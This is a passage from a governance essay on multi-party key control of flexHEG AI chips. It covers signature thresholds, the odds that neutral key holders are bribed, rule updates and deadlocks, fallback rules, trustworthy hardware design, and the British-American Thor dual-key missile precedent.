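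With one neutral key, the only number of required signatures that works is k = a + 1, where a is the number of keys each bloc holds. If each bloc holds two keys, a licence needs three of the five signatures. When A wants a licence and B objects, A can supply two signatures and B withholds two, so the neutral party decides every dispute between them.

The blocs gain little from having two keys each. Aarne and Petrie expect states to make their representatives vote together, so the second key adds no independent judgement. It can even do harm, because if A loses one of its keys, A and the neutral party can provide only two of the three signatures they need. B alone can then stop A's chips, so it has a reason to destroy one of A's keys. Three holders with one key each and a threshold of two would produce the same balance with fewer keys to attack. In both versions, destroying the neutral party's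 key would give each bloc a veto over the other's chips.

### Bribery, pressure and collusion

Adding neutral parties can make a corrupt decision harder to arrange, but the threshold determines which bloc benefits. Suppose each bloc has two keys and a 10 per cent chance of being able to bribe or pressure any given neutral party, while the other neutral parties vote honestly against it:

| Neutral keys | Threshold | Neutral votes the owner needs if its rival refuses | Neutral votes the rival needs to block | Chance the owner can force a licence | Chance the rival can force a refusal |
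|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 3 of 7 | 1 | 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 4 of 7 | 2 | 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 5 of 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.1% | 27% |

Three neutral parties with a threshold of four protect both sides best. The percentages assume that each neutral party resists or gives way to pressure independently, but three countries that sell to the same market, or depend on the same power for their defence, may give way together. Suitable candidates are also scarce, because a neutral party needs enough expertise to judge the evidence. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea know a great deal about making chips, but all three are American allies.

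The two blocs could also collude. Together they have four signatures, enough under a threshold of three or four to approve each other's forbidden training runs even if every neutral party objected. They could refuse licences to a state outside both blocs, since the neutral parties have too few keys to license its chips alone. The condition for two blocs protects A and B from each other but doesn't protect other owners from A and B acting together.

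Aarne and Petrie suggest letting any one of several major states sign a valid licence. A chip would stop only if all of them refused to sign, which would protect a small country with a reliable ally among them. But a major state on the list could sign licences for its own chips, so its promise would be no more credible than if it held the switch alone. Petrie and colleagues also mention requiring signatures from a majority or all of a set of governments.

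### Approving new rules

The holders of flexHEG keys would vote on the rules inside the chips as well as on any licences. In Aarne and Petrie's basic proposal, a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must all sign each new version of the rules. Each version expires after a set time, such as three months, so owners cannot keep using an old one. If the approvers cannot agree on a replacement, a majority can extend the current version.

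Requiring consensus among approvers makes it hard for one group to use the rules for its own political ends. But even the approver least worried about AI then has to agree to each new restriction. A larger group will probably include someone even less worried, and will take longer to agree. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver, which would give them a stake in the rules without adding dozens of vetoes.

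Requiring a supermajority would stop one approver from blocking everyone else. States could have different numbers of votes, and even a large company might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. But a supermajority could approve a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly by one state, perhaps to make that state share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. A state might still accept a supermajority rule if it could not tell whether it would later be in the minority or would need help against another state that had become too powerful.

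The threshold could vary by decision. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within an agreed range. An update could also change who votes on later updates. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as Davidad who devised the original flexHEG, calls for "a quorum to change the quorum" in a recorded talk, *flexHEG*. This would let one country or a few start a scheme and admit others later without making new chips.

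Key holders could use the same feature to expel a member. In the example with five keys, if three signatures were enough to change the list of holders, A and the neutral party could remove B. Requiring four would prevent this, since either bloc could block a change by withholding its two signatures. The two blocs could still agree to replace a neutral party they no longer trusted, and the holders could still replace one lost key.

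### When the holders disagree

When an approver vetoes new rules, the old ones normally stay in force. But if the rules expire, the approver can refuse to sign the next version and wait until the current one runs out and every device locks. The veto then stops the chips, just as a veto over licences would. Aarne and Petrie propose extensions mainly to prevent this.

Licences can also pressure an owner to accept new rules. Petrie and Aarne describe licences that specify a minimum firmware version, so an owner who rejects an update eventually loses the use of its chips. If licences required three signatures and new rules required five, the three licence signers could force an owner to install an update, but only if all five signers had approved it.

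The number of signatures needed for an extension is hard to choose. If one is enough, an approver could publicly sign a stricter version of the rules, secretly extend the old version, and keep using it in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. If an extension needs signatures from two of three approvers, any two can refuse together and make demands of the third.

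Aarne and Petrie suggest two technical remedies for secret extensions. Chips could attest which version they are running and block any return to an older one, although a state could claim to have lost the chips it was hiding. Each approver's private key could also be kept in a secure device that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign conflicting versions, though the details of that device still need research.

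For licences, the choice is between designs that stop in a deadlock and designs that keep running. The table uses the hypothetical owner with 600,000 licensed chips, 30-day licences and a replacement time of 540 days. The rival bloc and the owner's bloc have two keys each, and a neutral party has one:

| Rule | Compliant owner, only the rival refuses | Exit cost after a breach, only the owner's bloc signs |
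|---|---|---|
| All five must sign | Chips stop | $14.7 billion |
| Three of five must sign | Chips keep running | $14.7 billion |
| Any one holder can extend a licence | Chips keep running | None |
| All five must sign, but unlicensed chips run at 20 per cent speed | Chips slow down | $11.8 billion |

The three-of-five rule does best on both counts, provided that the neutral party votes correctly and on time. In case its decision is slow, the neutral party could be allowed to extend a licence on its own for seven days, up to four times. Honest owners could then keep working during an investigation, but an owner that had cheated could gain another 16.8 million chip-days.

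Stopping the chips by default is safer if a single forbidden training run could cause a catastrophe, but keeping them running is safer if false accusations and quarrels are more likely than breaches. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome a veto that stops AI work, because they think all the major powers should have to consent to such a risky technology. Aarne and Petrie consider such a veto most practical if it covers research chips, while chips that run existing models fall back on a more restrictive set of rules.

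### Fallback rules, ratchets and voluntary commitments

This fallback is the baseline ruleset that Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. If chips could always return to it, a deadlock would do less harm, and the approvers might not need a separate power to extend the rules. States might also be more willing to accept majority voting, because a state that lost a vote could refuse the new rules and still do ordinary work. But a major power would probably not accept being excluded from frontier research indefinitely.

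With a baseline of 20 per cent speed, the owner's 600,000 licensed chips would do the work of 120,000, enough to complete a large training run within days. A limit on speed would therefore be a poor safeguard by itself. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the interim report on flexHEG, suggested a baseline that limits only cluster size, meaning the number of chips that can work together. They wanted owners to have a permanent right to return to it, so that the approvers could not force ever more intrusive rules on them. However, as Petrie and Aarne acknowledge, nobody could repair a security flaw in a permanent baseline without the owners' cooperation.

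A ratchet protects owners by letting the rules become looser but never stricter. The simplest version has no compulsory updates, so owners install only those that give them more freedom. Aarne and Petrie think this could suit the period after a major AI accident, when governments agreed that the danger was real but disagreed about its extent. New chips might at first block all large workloads, and later updates could permit those that researchers had found safe. But governments could not tighten the rules in response to new evidence of danger, or if better training methods made computations below the original limit dangerous.

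Dalrymple wants updates to be able to permanently rule out certain future policies. Petrie and colleagues think this is most likely infeasible in early versions. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for unchangeable firmware to recognise them, while keeping the rules general enough to be useful. The people who control the rules would also have to choose to limit that control.

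Owners could avoid an outside rule-maker through what Petrie and colleagues call binding commitments. An owner sets a rule on its own chips for a fixed period, cannot remove it before the period ends, and lets others verify that it is in place. Two rivals could exchange such commitments and renew them early. If each committed for a year and renewed after six months, a missed renewal would give the other side six months' warning.

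This arrangement gives nobody a switch over the owner's chips, so nobody has the leverage that comes with one. It also creates no lasting exit cost, because an owner that waits for its commitment to expire gets its chips back without restrictions, whereas an owner that depends on licences loses the use of its chips.

### Hardware that both sides can trust

A voting rule does not protect an owner if a hidden function lets one party stop the chips without collecting signatures. Dalrymple therefore demands that the hardware restrict computing only under openly disclosed policies, with no "secret lever" for shutting down an owner's operations. The demands also bar the hardware from ever helping an authority secretly monitor the owner, whatever later updates contain.

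This demand addresses the suspicion Pakistan and China had of American technology, but it does not limit what a disclosed policy can contain. A published rule could still let the key holders refuse any licence for any reason, which would leave the owner dependent on their goodwill. Dalrymple also wants policies that can change as often as every ten minutes, so that governments can respond to an AI emergency. No owner could study a new policy that quickly, so disclosure would often come too late for the owner to object.

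Existing security components are a quick starting point, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that they are good enough for rival states. Commercial designers plan for weaker attackers and hurry to release products, and buyers can seldom judge how secure a chip is. Open designs, such as OpenTitan (a root of trust) and seL4 (the core of an operating system), are easier to examine.

An open design can still contain a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two published encryption standards. They suggest that engineers from rival states design new components together and justify every choice to one another. Joint design matters most for the sealed enclosure, because physical protection is less developed than cryptography.

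Software may be easier to agree on. Dalrymple cites HACMS, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA, as evidence that engineers can build software without exploitable bugs. The project used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Each side could check the proof on its own computers. Dalrymple concedes that such proofs would take a lot of work for software as complex as Nvidia's drivers, and he is less certain about defence against physical attack.

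As an alternative to joint design, each bloc could supply its own processor, as described earlier, and the chip would run only if both processors agreed. This is a unanimity rule in hardware, so the condition for two blocs applies here too. If a neutral maker supplied a third processor and any two of the three could decide, neither bloc could run or stop the chip alone. Both blocs would still have to trust the component that counts the processors' votes and the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc.

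The two sides would still need to watch the chips' production, because inspectors cannot fully examine a finished chip without destroying it.

### The Thor missiles

Nautilus Institute's *United Kingdom Nuclear Weapon Command Control and Communications* records that the Royal Air Force operated American Thor ballistic missiles in Britain under dual-key control from 1958 to 1963. The British and American governments both had to consent before the missiles could be used in a nuclear attack.

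The arrangement was partly meant to make the missiles acceptable in Britain. According to Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, the United States had proposed using American crews, but domestic politics made this difficult for the British government. RAF crews operated the missiles instead, while the warheads stayed under American control because an American law, the McMahon Act, restricted the sharing of nuclear technology.

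The question of a second key came up again when the United States planned to base cruise missiles in Britain. In February 1983 Lord Kennet asked the government what it would cost to have an equivalent British "finger on the safety catch". The government replied that Britain had owned and manned the Thor system, apart from a small American force that guarded the warheads, and estimated what Britain would have to pay to provide 160 cruise missiles itself (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, *HL Deb 16 February 1983 vol 439 cc328-9WA*, 1983). It apparently assumed that Britain would have to own the missiles to hold a key.

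Thor shows that two governments can share control of a vital system for several years, and that this can make foreign technology politically easier to accept. But the two governments were close allies with a common enemy. Both also had to agree to a launch, which suits a weapon because the missile stays on the ground if either refuses. If licensing general-purpose chips required the same agreement, one refusal could stop a hospital's computers. Thor is therefore a better precedent for requiring joint approval of unusually dangerous training runs, where a refusal would leave other work running.

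### What changes for the owner

With a neutral vote and the right threshold, shared control removes the most direct objection to a single verifier. A rival acting alone can no longer stop the owner's chips to win a trade dispute, and a thief needs more than one key. Attacking the key holders during a war would also be less attractive if both blocs' chips depend on the same keys, because destroying enough keys to end licensing would stop the attacker's chips too, unless the attacker had already unlocked its own.

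Shared control still lets the neutral party demand concessions if B refuses to sign, because A then needs its signature. While A and B both sign, the neutral party has no leverage because their signatures are enough. Under the equal-split bargaining formula, a neutral party that would lose nothing from a shut-off could demand half of the owner's $14.7 billion loss, or about $7.35 billion. A single verifier could demand only $5 billion in the base case, because it would also lose something from a shut-off. Having three neutral parties and a threshold of four of seven would weaken each one's leverage, since A would need only two of them and could turn to another if one asked too much.

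Several neutral parties can also make better use of uncertain evidence than one can. Suppose B accuses A of cheating whether or not A has cheated, and a neutral party believes a true accusation 80 per cent of the time and a false one 5 per cent of the time. With one neutral party, the threat of refusal adds 75 per cent of $14.7 billion, or about $11 billion, to the expected cost of cheating. With three neutral parties, two of which must side with B to block a licence, the figure rises to about $13.1 billion. This improvement depends on the neutral parties making their mistakes independently, which they probably would not do if they all relied on the same intelligence report. B might also still refuse to show them its best evidence.

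A leading state would also have to accept that it could lose a vote on whether its own chips run. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that manufacturers would prefer one standard to several conflicting ones, which is an economic reason to accept multilateral standards for chips. It compares such standards to those of the International Civil Aviation Organization, which nearly 200 countries have adopted. The comparison supports common technical rules better than it supports shared keys, because the aviation body sets standards but has no switch that can ground a country's aircraft.

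Even a fair panel has no power over chips outside the scheme. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They attribute about 1.1 million of the rest to China and the remaining 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. A state that secretly held some of those chips could keep using them even if it lost every vote on its licences.
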